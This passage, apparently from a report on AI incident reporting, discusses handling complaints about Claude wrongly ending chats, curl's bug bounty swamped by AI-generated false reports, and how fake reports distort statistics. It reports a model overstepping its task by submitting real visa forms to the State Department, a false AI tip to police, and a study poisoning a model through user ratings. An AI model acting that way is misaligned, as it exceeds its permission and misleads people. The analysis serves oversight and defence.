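Dai and colleagues name a related behavior, review bombing, as a serious concern for any system that collects reports from the public. Review bombing is when a crowd gives a product bad reviews, often to protest something else its maker has done. A developer could receive a wave of false reports in the same way after an unpopular price rise.

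### The end of curl's bug bounty

In 2026, a flood of bad reports led the curl project to stop paying people for reporting security flaws. The project makes a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. It had run a bug bounty since April 2019, with rewards ranging from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The bounty uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid out over $100,000, according to curl's founder (Stenberg, in *The pressure*, and earlier posts).

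In the early years, more than 15% of the reports described real flaws. In 2025, as people sent in more reports written by AI, the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers had to read at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, instead of six or seven.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report sent to curl in May 2025 that explained an attack in detail and included output from a debugging tool. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the output was invented. But Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thinks many people who sent such reports believed that the AI had found something, so many of the reports were probably sent in good faith.

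Stenberg tried several defenses. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026.

It is unclear how much the bounties contributed to the rise in reports. Similar projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise. At a conference in February, a member of another project said its security reports had risen by 600% although it had never offered a bounty.

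By April, about 15% to 16% of curl's reports were correct again, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI tools therefore probably caused most of the recovery. They also made good reports easier to produce, and curl was soon receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024.

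### When feedback also trains the model

False reports normally waste time or mislead an analyst. If the developer also trains its model on feedback, false reports can change how the model behaves for everyone.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an ordinary user could change in this way. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker got the model to state a falsehood some of the time and gave those answers a thumbs-up. The researchers then trained a small open model on about 200 of these ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

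One falsehood was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about such inventions 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer that checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

Adding honest ratings did little to help. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without malicious ratings and 73% of the time with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. By contrast, in a simple count of reports, 100 fakes among 10,000 could shift a group's share by only about one percentage point.

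The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the invented facts appeared in only 16% of the answers. Insecure code was an exception. With the original 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's solutions contained the planted weakness. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

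This is a warning for actions such as ending a chat, because a model that can end chats can also continue them, and users might push it toward continuing. But the experiment used small models and simulated ratings, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

Training on complaints could go wrong even if nobody were malicious. In the earlier example of 304 complaints about ended chats, 294 were false. If the developer used each complaint as a training example for not ending similar chats, about 29 of every 30 examples would be wrong, and the model would learn to put up with abuse.

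The safest rule is to keep complaints out of training until a reviewer has confirmed them. This takes time and leaves far fewer examples. There are too many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to check one by one, so the developer could limit how many it uses from each account and have people read a random sample. A random audit of ended chats would provide examples that no complainant had selected.

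### Fourteen fake reports

A few fake reports can also change a statistic about a small group. Suppose a developer investigates any language whose share of complaints about ended chats is more than twice its share of the chats that Claude ended. Of 300 complaints, 12 (4%) concern Portuguese chats, which are also 4% of ended chats, so nothing looks wrong.

Fourteen fake complaints, which one person could write in an afternoon, would be enough to trigger an investigation. Portuguese chats would then account for 26 of 314 complaints, or 8.3%, and the apparent ratio would rise from 1 to just over 2.

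If the developer used a proper test, an attacker would need more fakes, because a share of 8.3% could easily arise by chance when the true share is below 8%. With a single significance test at the 5% level, it would take 23 fakes to get the result that the true share was above 8%. With the betting test described earlier, it would take roughly 30 if they arrived mixed in with the genuine complaints. But if the developer only tested whether Portuguese chats had more than their 4% share of complaints, seven fakes would be enough. None of these tests can distinguish fake complaints from genuine ones, so a stricter threshold only increases the number of fakes the attacker has to write.

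### Hiding a real problem

Fake reports can also hide a real problem, as the flood of headache reports did in the drug X example. Suppose Claude really is ending Portuguese chats by mistake, and 36 of the 300 complaints are about those chats, or 12%, three times the share the developer would expect. If someone sends 600 fake complaints about English chats, the Portuguese share falls to 36 of 900, or the expected 4%, and the statistics no longer show a problem.

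Hiding a problem takes more work than inventing one. The attacker would need more than 150 fake reports to bring the share below 8%, compared with 14 to raise it above 8% in the previous example. The osteonecrosis study gives an idea of how strong masking can be in real data. A few groups of drugs dominated the reports, partly because of lawsuits, and removing those groups raised the ratios for other drugs about 2.35-fold.

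The developer can guard against this by looking at counts as well as shares. The flood doesn't remove the 36 Portuguese complaints, so if the usual number is 12, a chart of Portuguese complaints alone would show that they had tripled.

A flood of fake reports can also hide a real problem by using up the reviewers' time. Suppose 10 of the 300 complaints are true and staff can read only 100. A random sample of 100 would include about three of the true ones, but only about one if 600 fakes were added.

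### What a match in the log proves

Each ended chat leaves a record, so the developer can require every complaint to match one. This would eliminate all 600 fake reports about English chats if the attacker had simply made them up. VAERS can't check a report that a vaccine turned someone green in this way, because it has no such record.

But a match proves only that the action happened, not that it was wrong. All 304 complaints in the earlier example came from people whose chats Claude had ended, so matching would remove none of the 294 false ones.

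Some true reports also have no match in the log, because the log is incomplete or the report comes from an outsider who has no transcript, such as the police in Philadelphia. It is therefore better to keep unmatched reports in a separate queue than to discard them, especially if they describe something serious.

A second rule could be to count only one report per ended chat, so that 50 complaints from one angry user about the same chat would count as one. Little information would be lost if staff merged the extra messages instead of deleting them, since a relative's message might explain something the user left out.

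With both rules in place, the attacker in the Portuguese example would have to get Claude to end 14 chats. This takes some effort and produces 14 transcripts full of abuse, which a reviewer would reject. If the developer runs its tests only on confirmed misfires, these fakes waste the reviewer's time but don't affect the result.

A cleverer attacker could find a real fault, trigger it repeatedly and report it each time. The reports would be true and worth investigating, but they would exaggerate how often ordinary users run into the fault. Counting affected accounts as well as affected chats would limit the exaggeration, unless the attacker had many accounts.

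### Judging the reporter

Developers could also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were correct. But a rare mistake will rarely affect the same user twice, so most honest reporters will have no record. Giving newcomers little weight would discount nearly all the people the developer most needs to hear from, while giving them full weight would let an attacker keep opening new accounts to submit false reports.

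HackerOne, the platform curl used to receive reports, has a reputation system. Stenberg writes that this system and the platform's other settings were not enough to keep bad reports out. He would still like better tools of this kind, including limits on how often people can report and a minimum account age.

Weighing complaints by the reporter's record can also be unfair. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects a novelist's first complaint because the case is borderline. The novelist's second complaint then counts for less, even though someone who writes violent fiction every day is more likely than most users to run into the same mistake again. It would be safer to use the record only to decide which complaints to read first.

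Excluding a whole class of reporters can remove real problems along with distorted reports. Qi and colleagues found 47 drugs that seemed to be linked to osteonecrosis, but only 35 still met their statistical criteria when they used only reports from health professionals. Glutamine, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, dropped out because all 22 of its cases had come from consumers. Sickle-cell disease can itself cause osteonecrosis, so the link to glutamine may have been a false alarm, but the filter would also have removed a real danger that only consumers had reported. Excluding only the reports filed by people who identified themselves as lawyers removed just one drug. That filter is too weak because many reports that lawyers solicit are submitted by consumers.

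Charging a small fee for each report would discourage floods of reports. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl partly because it would keep out some people who had found real flaws. A fee would be worse for a chatbot, since users would have to pay to report that the model had just closed their chat without good reason.

### Turning honest people away

By July 2026, the curl maintainers were so tired that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In the first week after reopening, they received seven reports rather than the surge they had feared, and one described a real flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

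That autumn, a single report revealed a flaw so serious that curl moved its next release forward by a few weeks. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that it was only the third flaw the project had rated "high" since 2021. The report would have had to wait if it had arrived in July.

A large AI company has much less reason than volunteers do to protect its reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each of the 304 complaints, reading them all takes about 51 hours, little more than one person's working week, for a product with 100 million conversations a month. The developer should need strong evidence of a flood before discarding complaints unread.

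Punishing people for false reports is risky too. In August, curl banned a researcher who seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI", according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. An AI company that did the same might ban a customer for believing what its own product said. The threat of a ban would also make honest users even more reluctant to report.

A developer could penalize only people who provably fake evidence, for example by sending a screenshot that contradicts the log. Someone who just misunderstood the rules needs an explanation of why Claude ended the chat.

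## How should reports be collected, investigated and passed on?

A developer should make reports easy to send, check each one against the log and the written rules, and tell the reporter what it found. Outside bodies are better suited to severe cases and to complaints the developer has ignored. No current law clearly gives them a role when a model wrongly ends a chat.

Even a company with good monitoring needs a proper process for handling reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services. People reported 38.3% of those incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest.

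### Choices to make in advance

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues describe the choices involved in designing a system that collects reports about one AI product, combines them over time and prompts action when certain patterns appear. They knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases mix news stories about many products, and bug bounties usually deal with each flaw separately.

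The developer, a customer, a regulator or a charity could run the reporting system. The developer knows when it changed the model, can consult the logs and can fix the fault, but it can also define the scope too narrowly or ignore what it finds. A customer, such as a hospital that uses an AI scribe, can change how its staff use the product and put pressure on the supplier. A regulator or charity sees little beyond the reports, but it can go to court or to the press. Charities may also run out of money, and UberCheats, a browser extension for checking couriers' pay, no longer exists.

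The organizer must also decide who may report. Users can supply most of the reports about chats that have ended, but when an agent emails strangers, a system open only to users would exclude nearly everyone who could notice a mistake.

Dai and colleagues compare two US systems to show why someone has to combine the reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns across those complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in them. VAERS staff look for vaccines with unusually many reports of the same problem. A developer that answered every complaint about an ended chat but never counted them would satisfy some users but overlook the eight Portuguese short stories.

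The last choice is what triggers action. The alarm rules described earlier can do this if someone with the power to change the model has agreed beforehand to follow them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had no such agreement with YouTube when it collected reports of videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

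### What the playwright sends

In a hypothetical case, a playwright pastes a scene into Claude in three parts and asks for sharper dialogue. In the scene, a man screams insults at his kitchen robot. After the third part, Claude ends the chat.

The "Give feedback" button is already in the right place, because the playwright sees it while she still remembers what she was doing. Every extra question will make some users give up, so the developer should ask only for what it can't look up.

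| Information | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What the user was trying to do | User | Shows that the insults were lines from a play |
| What seemed wrong, from a short list | User | Separates complaints about mistakes from complaints about rules |
| Whether anyone is in danger | User | Puts urgent reports first |
| Permission to read the conversation | User | Lets a reviewer judge the case |
| Whether the model, a classifier or staff acted | Log | Sends the report to the right team |
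| Model version, instructions and settings | Log | Links the report to others about the same version |
| Attached files and saved memories | Log, with permission | Makes an accurate re-run possible |

The playwright takes less than a minute to pick "I was writing fiction" and add that the insults were meant for the robot in the scene.

Some reports won't fit this form. Dai and colleagues give the example of a person whose partner has been told by a chatbot for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". The form needs a way to report a series of conversations, because no single message is the problem in a case like this.

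Permission to read a conversation should be separate from permission to keep it as a test or use it for training. The playwright might let a reviewer read her scene but not want her unpublished play in a training set. If she refuses all three, the developer can still confirm from the log that Claude ended the chat after three messages. The developer should count her report as unverified instead of rejecting it, or it will lose reports from the people with the most private conversations.

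### Sorting and judging reports

Reports from people in danger shouldn't wait in a queue. According to Anthropic, Claude.ai already shows a banner with helplines when a classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. Using the same banner on the report form would offer help before staff read the report.

Software can sort the rest, but it will make mistakes. If three of a month's 304 complaints come from people in danger, and the software has a 90% chance of recognizing each one, it has a 27% chance of missing at least one. Since 304 complaints a month is only about ten a day, a person can skim them all. A company with thousands a day would have to rely on software and have people check a random sample of the reports it marked as minor.

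A reviewer then compares the transcript with the written rule. In the playwright's case, Claude had not tried to redirect the conversation, so ending it was a mistake even if the reviewer believes she meant the insults for Claude.

It helps investigators to read the transcript before the user's explanation. If the mistake is obvious from the transcript alone, Claude had enough information to avoid it. If it becomes clear only from the explanation, Claude may have needed to ask a question first, which calls for a different fix.

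A second reviewer should judge difficult cases without seeing the first verdict, and the developer can record cases on which the reviewers still disagree as borderline. Both reviewers should decide before anyone re-runs the conversation, because a model can make the same mistake consistently. For example, a model that ends the same chat in 900 of 1,000 attempts could be wrong all 900 times.

### Running the conversation again

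Suppose engineers re-run the playwright's conversation 1,000 times and Claude ends it 300 times. They might then label every insult as a line of dialogue and run the conversation another 1,000 times. If Claude ended it only 10 times, that would suggest it had mistaken the character's insults for the playwright's own.

Claude might also end none of the 1,000 chats. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an action with a very low probability can happen once and then not again in thousands of runs. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs won't reproduce it. Engineers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

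The re-run may also differ from the original. The playwright's saved memories might have affected Claude's decision, the developer might have changed the instructions since, or the original server might have been faulty.

A failure to reproduce the ending therefore doesn't show that the playwright was lying or that the first ending was correct. The 1,000 runs do set an upper limit, by the rule of three, of about 0.3% on the probability that Claude ends this conversation under the tested conditions. That may still be too high, because if 50,000 similar conversations took place in a month, up to 150 of them could have ended in the same way.

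Re-running a reported conversation can also distinguish between two faults that look identical in the monthly totals. Two misfires per million conversations could mean that one conversation in 150,000 has some unusual feature, such as insults in a script, that makes Claude end it 30% of the time. It could also mean that Claude has a two-in-a-million chance of ending any conversation. Running the reported conversation 1,000 times would produce about 300 endings in the first case and almost certainly none in the second. In the second case, engineers would learn nothing from studying the playwright's scene and would do better to add a safeguard to every ending, such as a second model that must agree before the chat closes.

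Engineers usually re-run only the last step, giving the model the conversation up to the final answer. Anthropic does this with older conversations that users have shared through the feedback button. The model treats the earlier answers as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. If Claude had already begun to treat the playwright as abusive in its second answer, this method would preserve the misunderstanding and overstate how often such conversations end badly. Starting from the first message avoids that problem but requires a simulated user, who may not write like the playwright.

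### The fix and the reply

A developer can quickly change the model's instructions, for example by telling Claude to check whether insults belong to a fictional character. Retraining takes longer but may work in more situations. After the Philadelphia tip and similar incidents, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make further misbehavior less likely, according to Fortune.

Engineers should test the fix on the playwright's conversation and on other scripts that they did not use to develop it. They also need to re-run abusive chats that Claude was right to end. Otherwise, a model that never ends chats would pass.

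Conversations from reports can remain useful as tests for years. Anthropic had newer models continue shared conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Older models had handled some of these conversations badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The test measures how well a model recovers when a conversation has started badly, not how often its own conversations would go badly.

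The developer must then check whether the fix works in real use. If the fault normally produced two reports a month, there would be about a 14% chance of getting none in a month even if the fix did nothing. A better check is therefore to search the log for every ended chat that contains a script and have experts read those chats.

Dai and colleagues list two ways to tell people about the outcome: a public notice and a message to those who reported the problem. The playwright should get a message saying that Claude was wrong to end the chat without first trying to redirect the conversation, and that the company has removed any mark against her account. Someone whose complaint was wrong should get an explanation of the rule and a chance to have a different reviewer look again. Good replies may encourage more people to report, so the developer should note when it began sending them.

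### Banned users and outsiders

A banned user can't use a report button inside the product. They may not be able to report from another account either, because OpenAI may also ban a person's other accounts and tries to stop them from creating new ones. Banned users can appeal, but OpenAI reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", so the reviewers may not look into what else went wrong.

Developers could learn about other mistakes from ban appeals by adding one question to the form, asking whether the system did anything else that seemed wrong before the ban. If someone was banned after Claude ended five of their chats, the reviewer of the appeal should also check whether Claude was right to end those chats. Successful appeals should go into the same database as other user reports, labeled as appeals so that analysts can exclude them when tracking trends in ordinary reports.

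Anthropic also provides an email address, usersafety@anthropic.com, for feedback on how Claude handles sensitive conversations. People can write to it without an account, but a police officer with a strange tip would have no reason to know it exists. A public web form that requires no login would be easier to find. An outsider could paste in the suspicious message and say when it arrived, as the Philadelphia police could have done, and the developer could search its logs for the text.

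Replies to outsiders need more care than replies to users, because a stalker might use the form to find out whether someone uses Claude and what they discuss with it. The developer can usually say that one of its systems sent the message and that it has dealt with the problem, without naming the user or sharing the conversation.

### Two proposals for outside reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists what a government must specify before it sets up a reporting system: which events to report, what to say about them, who must or may report, and who receives the information. Two proposals from 2025 differ on these points.

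*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system to help regulators learn which harms AI is causing. Developers would have to report a few kinds of severe event, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, while users and others could report lesser harms voluntarily. The list of events that must be reported should start short because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, so the FDA would receive reports of failures in AI medical devices.

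Longpre and colleagues focus on reporting individual flaws to the people who can fix them. Dai and colleagues say this proposal reviews the law and current disclosure methods, and provides a worksheet for describing a flaw and a sample workflow for reporting it. They would adopt much of the proposal, but object that disclosing flaws one by one does not combine the reports or link patterns among them to action.

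The playwright could send a voluntary report under the plan by Gailmard and colleagues, but an agency would probably give it low priority. The worksheet seems better suited to a researcher who has reproduced the fault than to a user who has seen it once. For 200 people with one closed chat each, the developer's own system is still the most practical place to start.

### How aviation protects people who report

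Pilots have reason to keep quiet about their mistakes because they could be punished for them. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reduces that risk. Pilots and other aviation workers send voluntary reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but it agrees not to suspend a pilot's certificate over an unintentional violation that the pilot promptly reported. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before it publishes reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

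They propose that AI companies should similarly avoid punishment if they report an incident promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent. The US government may be moving in this direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a White House task force urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is an AI software company, not a news organization, so its article is weak evidence of what the policy says.

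The comparison with pilots works less well for users like the playwright, who has done nothing wrong. It better fits a user who swore at Claude and fears that complaining will draw attention to the insults. A developer could promise never to review an account because of a report. As in aviation, the promise would not cover evidence the developer found in some other way, so abusive users could not gain immunity by filing a complaint.

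### What current rules cover

None of the main rules in California, the EU or Washington clearly covers an ordinary wrongly ended chat:

| Rule | Who can report | Wrongly ended chat | Mistaken police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must, the public may | Almost never | Only in extreme cases |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Companies must | Only after serious harm | Possibly |
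| EU AI Act, complaints | Anyone | Only if the company broke the Act | Only if the company broke the Act |
| White House requirement | Companies must | Probably not | Probably, if a model sent it |

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as from developers. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the law limits these incidents to four kinds of event. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of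 a critical safety incident.

The playwright's closed chat falls far below this threshold. A staff decision to refer a case to the police would not qualify either, because nobody lost control of a model. The developer might have to report an incident if a model contacted the police by itself and officers then injured an innocent person, but the false tip in Philadelphia injured nobody.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes death or serious harm to health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have 15 days to report most such incidents, 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines apply to high-risk systems, which ordinary chatbots usually are not, but the Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose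 models to report serious incidents. If Claude ended a chat with a suicidal user who then died, there would be a strong case for reporting it, although it might be hard to show that ending the chat contributed to the death. A mistaken police referral could also qualify if it broke data protection law.

Article 85 of the Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think a company has broken it. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report such violations. But closing a chat by mistake does not by itself break the Act, so the playwright would probably have no valid complaint.

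The White House requirement followed incidents in Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a visa form, but when that failed to load, it found the real form. It submitted 20 incomplete applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or punish companies that failed to comply.

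The statement also did not define "incident". Read literally, the word could include every wrongly ended chat, but the statement was about the unauthorized use of government and other systems. A false tip that a model sent to the police would fit that description, but a referral by OpenAI's staff probably would not. The task force later put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to report "breaches, hacks, and other incidents", according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The October 9 statement offers no way for users to report anything.

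### The case against outside reporting

An outside body that took every complaint would need a lot of staff. If fifty products each drew 304 complaints a month, it would receive about 15,000 reports a month. At ten minutes per report, it would need roughly 16 full-time reviewers. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $2.4 million, almost a quarter of the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget, which Gailmard and colleagues put at $10 million.

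Without the logs, those reviewers also couldn't tell which reports were true. At a precision of 3%, only about 500 of the 15,000 would be. More information might not settle every case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Incidents are also hard to count consistently. If one company records a faulty update as a single incident and another records each of the 200 chats that such an update closed, the second company will appear to have 200 times as many incidents because it kept more careful records.

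Giving the outside body the transcripts would help with accuracy but create a privacy problem. A user who lets Anthropic read a conversation about drug use has not agreed to show it to a government agency. Removing the user's name may not be enough, because the details of a long conversation can identify them.

These are good reasons not to send every complaint to a regulator, but they are much weaker objections to reporting severe cases. Severe cases should be rare, and an investigator can ask the user for permission to see the transcript. If everything is left to the developer, it can ignore complaints or keep its findings to itself. An outside body could therefore also accept complaints that the company hasn't answered within, say, 30 days.

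For everything else, the developer could publish totals, which would not expose anyone's conversations. These can include usage figures, which Gailmard and colleagues consider essential for interpreting reports. For the invented month, the entry would list 100 million conversations, 10,000 chats ended by Claude, 304 complaints, 10 confirmed misfires, and an estimated 100 to 360 misfires in all, based on the random audit.
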